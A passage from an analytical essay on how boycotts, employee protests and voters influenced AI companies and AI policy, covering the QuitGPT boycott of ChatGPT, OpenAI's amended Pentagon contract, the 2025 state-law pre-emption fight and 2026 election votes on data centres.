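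Amazon and Microsoft also asked for a federal law at the time, as Microsoft had done in 2018. Congress did not pass one in the year Amazon had given it, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. Microsoft kept its restriction too, and in 2024 it barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

IBM interpreted its promise narrowly. In 2023 The Verge reported that the company had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching for the police and immigration services. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose facial recognition and that nobody would use it for mass surveillance. Amazon's pause covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and the company still allowed its use in finding missing people.

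American police could buy facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for them. Clearview sold mainly to the police and had no shoppers or office-software customers who might object. A public rule would have covered it too. San Francisco's 2019 ban, for example, applied to the city's own police, whichever company supplied the technology.

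### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, the campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began before OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Its organisers were angry that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates.) Others objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants' résumés with a system built on an OpenAI model. By February 2026, about 17,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

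The Pentagon agreement of 27 February made the campaign far larger, but the number of participants depends heavily on who is counted. Euronews (2026) reported on 2 March that the organisers claimed 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. The claimed total soon reached 2.5 million. The organisers later said that 4.5 million had joined, in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing.

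In the same interview, the organisers estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 people to cancel a subscription. MediaPost had earlier reported 1.5 million paid cancellations, more than seven times as many. MediaPost's figure probably includes people who took part in the campaign without cancelling, since the organisers have no obvious reason to understate their success. Psst.org did not verify either of the organisers' figures.

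If the figure of 200,000 is accurate and each of those people had paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost $4 million a month, or $48 million over a year. The invented company in the worked example above lost the same amount, but it had 4 million individual subscribers, while OpenAI had more than 50 million. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 at about $30 billion, and $48 million is 0.16% of that.

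The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so it had no stock market price that could fall. The figure is about 31 times the yearly revenue lost from 200,000 subscriptions, and somebody probably calculated it by multiplying lost revenue in a similar way.

#### The first days

The best-known figure for the boycott is the 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February, which means almost four times as many people removed the app as on Friday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), in which Sensor Tower first published the figure, also reports that daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days, which is a steadier measure. That is a large reaction, though the number of people who delete ChatGPT on a normal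 day may be small.

Use of the app changed much less. The number of Americans opening it fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Lee does not adjust for weekends, when fewer people are at work or school. Compared with the previous week, the number was down only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday.

Claude's gains were more visible. Its US downloads grew by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and on Monday 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time in Sensor Tower's data. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% and then 25%, so some of the newcomers were paying. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. The App Store ranks apps by recent downloads rather than total use, so a number of people too small for OpenAI to notice could greatly change Claude's position there.

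Claude had already been growing more popular since its Super Bowl advertisements. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reported that Similarweb, another firm that measures app use, found Claude's weekly US downloads were about 20 times their January level. It also reported Similarweb's warning that the Pentagon dispute might not explain the whole increase.

#### How much of ChatGPT's decline came from the boycott?

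Most of the fall in ChatGPT's market share, which is sometimes cited as evidence that the boycott worked, came before the boycott. According to *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026), ChatGPT's share of the mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, before OpenAI had signed any agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. Over the same year, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok's users are very unlikely to have chosen it because they objected to OpenAI's closeness to the Trump administration, since Musk has spent heavily on electing Republicans.

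A fairer test is whether the decline sped up in March, the month of the boycott. Apptopia, the firm behind those figures, also tracks each app's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbots. The March 2026 edition of its monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots*, shows ChatGPT's US share falling from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, an average of 2.5 percentage points a month. The April edition put the share at 38.7% for March, a fall of 3.3 points, which exceeds the earlier average by less than one point.

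Claude's share rose from about 4% to 10% in the same month, while ChatGPT's fell by about three points. Many of Claude's new users must therefore have come from other chatbots or been new to chatbots, and some will also have kept ChatGPT. An app's share falls when a rival brings new people into the market, even if nobody leaves the app. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% in March.

Subscriptions would be the best place to look for a lasting effect, because cancelling one costs OpenAI money. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to track Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers. If OpenAI's 50 million individual subscribers worldwide had left at the same rate, it would have lost almost 10 million, and the organisers' figure of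 200,000 would be about 2% of those departures. The comparison is rough because the panel is American and somewhat wealthier than average, but the boycott would have to have been many times larger than its organisers thought to account for most of the departures.

By contrast, only 72.5% of the 2,439 people who already paid for both services still had ChatGPT after six months. About a quarter had kept only Claude, while 5% had kept only ChatGPT. The boycott may explain this, since these people could leave OpenAI without giving anything up, but they may also have preferred Claude. YipitData warns that its results show an association, not a cause. Retention figures for the six months before the Pentagon agreement would help to separate the two explanations.

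In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The report linked the misses to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses. It also described the loss of subscribers as a continuing problem, but OpenAI had already missed a target for weekly users at the end of 2025, two months before the boycott took off.

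Claude lost some of its March gains but seems to have kept a good part of its new audience. Its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April, according to Statcounter figures published by TechRadar. Sensor Tower reported that Claude still had 10.3% of monthly users at the end of May.

ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott. In February, OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users, 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. In July it announced that it had more than a billion active users. In early December it told reporters that over 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Even if the December figure for paying users includes business users, the number of people paying rose by roughly 70%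 in the nine months after the boycott. It might have risen slightly more without the boycott.

The campaign was still going in June, when Caswell (2026) reported on it in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* and OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. By then, some supporters were targeting larger customers. The organisers told Psst.org that 500 people in Edinburgh had signed a request for the university to cancel its OpenAI contract, worth over a million dollars a year. Losing that contract would cost OpenAI about as much as 4,000 individual cancellations.

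### Why did OpenAI amend the contract?

If the boycott barely hurt OpenAI's business, lost revenue is a poor explanation for the change the company announced on 2 March. Altman could not have known then how small the loss would be, so he may have feared a larger one. But several other events that weekend could also explain the change.

Employees were objecting in public. Altman first addressed his apology to them in an internal post, which called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", and then shared it on X. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed the open letter, according to Townhall. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance (quoted in TechRadar). Staff also asked for independent lawyers to be allowed to read the whole contract.

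Journalists and lawyers had found a specific gap in the first version. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but Axios explained that this wording could have left out location histories, browsing records and financial details that the government buys from data brokers. A company can answer such a precise objection more easily than general anger, because it knows which words to change.

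The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree. It had just broken with Anthropic and was losing the public argument over surveillance. One of its officials told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Anthropic had reportedly asked for similar protection against the use of purchased data and failed to get it. OpenAI got it within days, after the outcry, when the Pentagon needed a willing supplier. C was therefore low for OpenAI, which could satisfy its critics without losing the contract.

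Public criticism very probably caused the amendment, since OpenAI had presented the original terms as strong enough two days earlier. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change was due to customers, staff or the press. Customers probably influenced OpenAI more by damaging its reputation than by taking their money away, as King's research on boycotts would suggest.

### What the amendment was worth

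OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, reproduces the new wording. The added clauses, which also cover purchased data, ban intentional or deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans and describe the ban as "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement.

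Lawyers who criticised the text focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". American surveillance law already forbids the NSA from intentionally targeting Americans when it collects foreigners' communications without a warrant. But the NSA still collects many messages between Americans and those foreigners, treats this as incidental, and can search the messages later. The text's ban on intentional surveillance might permit something similar. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could also be a problem if a court read it as allowing any lawful surveillance, because the original worry was about lawful surveillance.

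Outsiders also could not read the rest of the contract, where definitions or exceptions might weaken the published clauses. OpenAI answers that it runs its own safety systems on the models, that its cleared staff stay involved, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These are real safeguards if the company is willing to use them, but it would have to notice a violation on a classified network and then confront a government that had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Brown thought the new language dealt with the gap, but still wrote that people should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies.

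The amendment did not change the weapons clause, which bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause does not forbid that use where none of them requires it. OpenAI relies instead on running its models only in the cloud, which it says would not support fully autonomous weapons.

QuitGPT had asked for much more. Its organisers said that they would end the boycott only when OpenAI's executives stopped giving to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and when the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. They got part of what they wanted on surveillance. They have since started a second campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse money from a super PAC that Brockman helps to fund. The boycott did not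 change what he does with his money, so they are now trying to make it less useful to him.

### Do employees still have this power?

Belfield expected in 2020 that the supply of AI specialists would grow as more students took AI degrees, but left open whether demand would grow faster. Demand clearly did grow faster for the most sought-after researchers. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that might have to pay that much to replace employees has good reason to listen to them.

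Ordinary engineers are in a less secure position. Belfield warned that workers would lose bargaining power if companies came to need less skilled staff, and coding agents could bring that about. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, over three times as many as a month before. If a team can do the same work with fewer engineers, its managers have less reason to keep all of them. But managers may also want to expand and hire more, so this pressure may not lead to layoffs.

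AI workers' shared culture has probably weakened more than their scarcity has. The workforce is much larger, and its members have not all come through the same few conferences. Belfield thought that people who favoured working with the military might one day be the better organised side. Time reported that in 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Google kept the contracts. That spring it also fired dozens of people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2018 it had been much more reluctant to punish a protest that so many of its staff supported.

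Threatening to quit also works less well when every likely employer does the same thing. An engineer who quit Google over Maven could find plenty of AI work with no connection to the military. By July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI each had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million. When Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop its limits, unhappy OpenAI staff again had somewhere to go. OpenAI's managers had to worry about losing staff and strengthening a rival when they decided how to answer that weekend's protests.

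## How do voters' views reach AI policy?

A law can bind every AI company at once, unlike a boycott or a staff protest. Most people say they want AI regulated, but by the November 2026 elections, Congress had passed no law governing the most capable models.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and found strong support for regulation in all seven countries. When shown pairs of imaginary regulations, people chose those aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. American respondents also preferred government oversight to self-regulation by technology companies. The American approach favours innovation and leaves much to the market, and Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that it fits public preferences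 worst of the major powers' approaches, even among Americans. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, who are the people politicians are most likely to meet.

A survey that asks only about AI measures what people think of it, but not its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician can ignore a majority at little risk if almost nobody in it will change their vote over the issue.

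### Why the majority can lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may fail to act on an interest that all its members share. Suppose a rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain twice as much as the companies would lose, but each company would still be willing to spend millions on lobbying against the rule. A person who spends an afternoon writing to Congress gives up time worth more than $10, barely affects the outcome, and would get the benefit anyway if other people's efforts succeeded. Olson thought that large groups mostly overcome this problem by compelling people to join or by offering members something that outsiders cannot have, as trade unions often do.

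In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Safety rules for frontier AI would cost a few companies a lot and protect everybody, and such laws are hard to pass. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because it usually takes somebody like Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, to rouse the public, often after a scandal. In client politics, a few companies benefit and everybody else pays a little and hardly notices. A proposed data centre causes a more even fight, because the people living beside it also have strong reasons to organise.

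The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Few voters followed the subject, political parties mostly left it alone, and organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this more to the managers' lobbying skill and politicians' deference to their expertise than to campaign donations. Business loses much of this advantage when voters start paying attention to an issue, because politicians then have a reason to learn about it and may win votes by opposing business.

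AI policy is well suited to quiet politics because it is technical and the companies know more about their models than anyone in government does. They can even draft the law themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than one already before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Many safety advocates also criticised the bill, but they could do so only because somebody had leaked it. A less closely watched company might have got further with a similar draft.

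### What makes people act

If AI isn't salient to the public, campaigners need to know which worries would make it more so. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose between concerns they might otherwise all rate highly.

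Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second and did well however the researchers worded them. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

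The test ranks messages against each other, so it does not measure whether even the best one would get anyone to act. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be the most compelling theme but not the one that gets people to call their representative. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. The researchers wanted to mobilise the public to reduce AI risk, so they had a practical interest in finding a theme that worked.

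A larger experiment gives more reason for doubt. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned some to read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, who promised higher productivity and new jobs in one version, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in another, and gave both sides in a third. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about policy and could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign.

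The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, compared with the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3 points |
| Balanced | up 4 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |

The political statements changed what people wanted from government, but none made people more willing to sign a petition. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, slightly overstates the result, since the pessimistic statement did not reduce willingness to sign. Most of the drop in willingness came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements tended to weaken people's existing views and move them towards the balanced petition. This may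 explain why parties had not made AI a central issue, since a party gains less from raising a subject if doing so moves voters towards the middle.

Across all the groups, nearly 43% of participants said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of the gap probably arose because the link to the petition appeared only at the end of the survey. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. This is unsurprising, since one speech rarely changes anyone's politics for long, but a real campaign would repeat its message for months.

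The experiment is also somewhat dated, because it took place before data centres became a national issue and its statements were about jobs and the economy. Two years later, many candidates were campaigning against the AI industry, and voters in dozens of towns had more consequential options than signing a petition.

### When governments ask

Governments sometimes ask for people's views between elections. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions in 2023. In 2024 the United States received 326, or about one for every million people, and Colombia received 73.

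Taking part was not easy. The American consultation, on whether developers should be free to publish powerful models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on a draft plan, and at least one respondent had trouble finding the plan. Australia made more effort, with two months for written comments, a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of smaller meetings. Individuals sent 74% of the American submissions and 36% of the Australian ones, while more than half of Colombia's respondents were academics.

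Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments had been responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The plan had the same structure as the draft and did not indicate what had changed, although the ministry told the researchers it had used people's comments. The American report did not show how comments had influenced it. Australia did more, linking particular submissions to its decisions and setting up a temporary group of experts.

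That verdict may be too harsh on the American agency. Many of the anonymous commenters wanted open models, and the agency's report recommended against restricting them for the time being, although the comments may not have influenced that recommendation. The low turnout is a more serious problem. An official who receives 326 comments learns what people who follow technology policy think, and knows that everyone else will probably not notice the government's decision. Olson would have predicted the low turnout, since commenting takes effort and each comment is unlikely to matter.

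### The fight over state laws

The pre-emption dispute of 2025 shows how much can depend on whether anyone is paying attention. Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no general AI law, so states had begun to write their own, and AI companies complained about having to follow many different sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting any federal rules in their place.

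This was client politics in Wilson's sense, and it drew little attention at first. The ban was a small part of a bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the ban and would have voted against it if she had. Once the ban became public, state attorneys general from both parties, governors and child-safety groups campaigned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

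Supporters of pre-emption tried again later that year but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But each attempt gave opponents another chance to publicise the issue, and one of the original votes later caused trouble for the lawmakers who had cast it.

In the 2026 campaign, Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts attacking House Republicans for backing a 2025 budget bill that included pre-emption of state AI laws. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reported that Democratic challengers then beat Republican incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. These wins are poor evidence that the advertisements worked. Almost every House Republican had voted for the bill, so Democrats could use the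 attack against nearly any incumbent who was already vulnerable. The bill also cut spending on health care for people with low incomes, which gave voters a more familiar reason to dislike it. Still, party strategists paid to remind voters of the AI vote more than a year later. Members of Congress who are asked to support pre-emption again now have to consider how opponents could use their vote in an advertisement.

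### Local votes on data centres

Voters had their most direct say on 3 November 2026, in 41 local ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Opponents of development won 40 of these, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejecting 13 that would have supported or eased construction, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. They may have objected to the added bureaucracy without being enthusiastic about data centres.

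In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centres by about two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. In June, Monterey Park in California banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The developer had already withdrawn in March. A local organiser told Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that later city councils could not overturn the ban even if developers funded the campaigns of friendlier candidates. An industry trade group replied that the vote made the area look "closed for business".

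Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, went further and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned $1 billion data centre there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Such a recall probably worries officials elsewhere more than a ban does, because they could lose their own jobs.

The 41 places were not a fair sample of the country. Measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised, which makes a lopsided result more likely. But opposition is common elsewhere too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported a Gallup survey in May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In an NBC News exit poll in November, 76% of voters were opposed, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported big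 majorities against. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek webinar that there was little partisan difference among places with restrictive votes.

Wilson's argument partly explains why opponents of data centres could win almost everywhere when supporters of AI regulation had won so little in Congress. People near a site expect higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on their water supply, and they already know each other. The form of the vote also matters. Somebody choosing a senator has to weigh AI against abortion, prices, immigration and every other issue, and will usually stick with their party. A ballot measure covers a single issue, so voters who care only slightly about data centres can vote against them without giving up anything they care about more. Low salience therefore weakens a majority much less in a local measure than in an election for office.

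People's objections sometimes went beyond the building itself. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard focus group participants call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. A year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had similarly argued that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. A town can vote on a data centre, but not on that system or on how OpenAI trains its models. The measures therefore show that people would use power over the AI industry if they had it, but reveal much less about which rules for AI models they would choose.

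### The race for governor in Texas

Texas was the most important race for both sides. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the state to account for 41% of the data centre capacity that the United States adds in 2028. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, with 56% of the vote, and became the first Democrat to win the office since 1990. She had trailed by six or seven points in the summer, and Abbott had begun the year with $105 million in campaign funds to her $3 million or $4 million, according to *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026).

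Hinojosa made data centres a main theme of her last weeks of campaigning. *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) reports that she promised to halt all approvals until the state passed laws to protect residents, and that days before the vote she vowed to "stop the data center takeover". When the University of Houston polled likely voters in October, 79% were in favour of limiting how many data centres Texas could have.

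Other Texas Democrats joined in. James Talarico, who won a seat in the US Senate, wanted to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas $3.3 billion. The new agriculture commissioner had promised to support communities fighting them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural voters understood that the same people who were closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. This made data centres an issue of taxes and schools, which more people vote on than technology.

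Candidates who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Republicans had long controlled all three states. Polls differ on how much data centres mattered in these Democratic victories, so it is unclear whether the issue decided them.

### Did AI decide how people voted?

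Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%. When the NBC News exit poll asked how much AI and data centres had influenced people's choice for Congress, 56% called them a major or crucial factor. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published that week, 42% of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important to them or the most important issue.

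The way the questions were asked helps explain why these results differ. Cygnal seems to have asked people for the main thing that drove their vote, so anyone who chose inflation could not also choose AI. The other two polls asked about AI or data centres by name, and somebody who cared about ten issues could call all ten important. Such questions exaggerate salience, since few people like to say that a problem in the news does not matter to them. Asking for one main reason understates it, because a voter who was furious about an electricity bill and blamed a data centre may well have told Cygnal that the cost of living drove their vote. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told Reuters that data centres connected economic development to "everyday concerns" such as bills, water and property rights.

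Commentators could therefore find support for the account they preferred. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the exit poll. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research poll, publicised by the campaign group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. The poll shows which party these voters preferred on the issue, but not that the issue changed anyone's vote. Climate Power also opposes much of what the losing side stood for, which may have influenced its choice to publicise the result.

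Another reading, which AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer, is that voters were punishing President Trump and his party. A good deal of evidence supports it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Newsweek listed approval of Trump, the cost of living and corruption, along with data centres, among the campaign's most discussed topics. Calvin Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, said shortly before the Texas result that Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong except to be "a visible member of Team Red".

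The numbers from Texas support Jillson. Hinojosa won 56% of the vote, so she beat Abbott by at least 12 points. If 1% of voters had switched from Abbott to Hinojosa because of AI, the margin would have moved by only two points. AI may well have mattered more in Texas than in the country as a whole, but it could explain the result on its own only if it had caused at least 6% of all the state's voters to switch. Democrats also succeeded in states with very different numbers of data centres, which suggests a broader cause.

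Newsweek offered one piece of evidence that AI affected the election results. It had rated every member of Congress on AI policy before the election, from sceptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. But Republicans in Congress were much more favourable to data centres than Democrats, so a bad year for Republicans would have removed many boosters whatever voters thought about AI. A fair test would compare boosters with more sceptical Republicans in equally competitive districts. The South Carolina Senate race is more suggestive because the Democrat who defeated Senator Darlene Graham had run advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". But the advertisements also tied data centres to Trump and the cost of living, so a voter could respond to them without caring about AI.

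Hostility to the technology industry also had limits. In California, a proposed 5% tax on billionaires' wealth appeared headed for defeat the morning after the election, according to Curi. The industry's leaders had paid for much of the campaign against it, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed it. Industry money was less effective elsewhere. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

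On the available evidence, AI is unlikely to have decided who controlled Congress or won the Texas governorship. It may have changed the result of some close races, but nobody has yet shown which ones.

### Changing what candidates promise

An issue can change policy without deciding an election. Abbott supported data centres until a few months before the vote. In August he became one of the first Republican governors to pause their grid connections. He also ordered an audit of the projects' power use, environmental effects and tax breaks, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. According to Kearney and Crooks, these orders put tens of billions of dollars of projects in doubt. Abbott gave them while he was still ahead in the race or close to it.

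Abbott was probably responding to demand on the Texas grid as well as to fear of voters. Developers had asked to connect more than 400 gigawatts of data centres, roughly what it would take to power the entire southern United States, and any governor might have stopped that. But rural residents, many of them in areas that Republicans rely on, had also turned against the projects. Abbott's orders addressed both problems, and he left himself room to retreat by making the permit ban temporary and expecting the audit to finish by the end of 2026.

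Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took both governors' shifts as a sign of growing public resistance, but admitted that he had not seen their private polling. Mills gives no details of what Shapiro changed, so Shapiro is a weaker example than Abbott. Shapiro won another term and Abbott lost, so moving towards voters' views did not guarantee re-election. But developers in both states faced a less friendly governor before anybody had voted.

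In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold suggested a reason why a governor would give way on an issue that so few people name as their main reason for voting. Politicians consider both the opinions people hold now and those they might form if an opponent brought the subject to their attention. They are trying to avoid attacks like the one on "Data Center Darline". A candidate who adjusts early deprives the opponent of that advertisement, and loses few votes by adjusting if the policy is unpopular anyway. Baron described the same anticipation among companies.

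This also means that Cygnal's 1% may understate what voters achieved. By November, both candidates in Texas wanted to restrict data centres, though they differed over how far to go. A voter who cared only about data centres had less reason to choose between them than in July. When rivals move towards the public on an issue, it should matter less in deciding votes, even though it may have changed policy more than an issue on which they still disagree. The percentage of people who say that AI drove their vote is therefore a poor measure of the public's influence on AI policy.

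Politicians under this kind of pressure can make promises that demand little of them. When a governor halts new permits for a few months, it angers developers more than voters. Rules for AI models would be harder to promise in a slogan, harder for voters to check, and mostly outside a governor's control. Persily said that existing liability law would not be adequate for the most extreme AI risks, and also mentioned testing before release and incident reporting as safeguards. Very few of the voters who rejected a local data centre had been asked about either safeguard.

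### What officials have done since

Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, and it is not yet clear how long her moratorium would last. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, describes it as a pause until the state legislature meets that month to pass protections. Curi says it would continue until the legislature has passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, which could take until the session ends in the middle of the year. Most of the American data centres due to open in 2027 are already under construction, but a halt of more than six months would cause long delays to Texas data centres due to open in 2028. Most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

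The election followed a summer in which Congress worked on AI bills but enacted none. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but party leaders had not brought any of them to a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders to allow a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill to require a way to shut AI systems down, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the three proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

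Even an AI bill with support may never get a vote, because a few leaders decide what Congress votes on. Members can sponsor popular bills and take credit for them, knowing that they may never have to vote on them. Voters who hear that their senator has introduced an AI bill may reasonably think that Congress is acting on the issue.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

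- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
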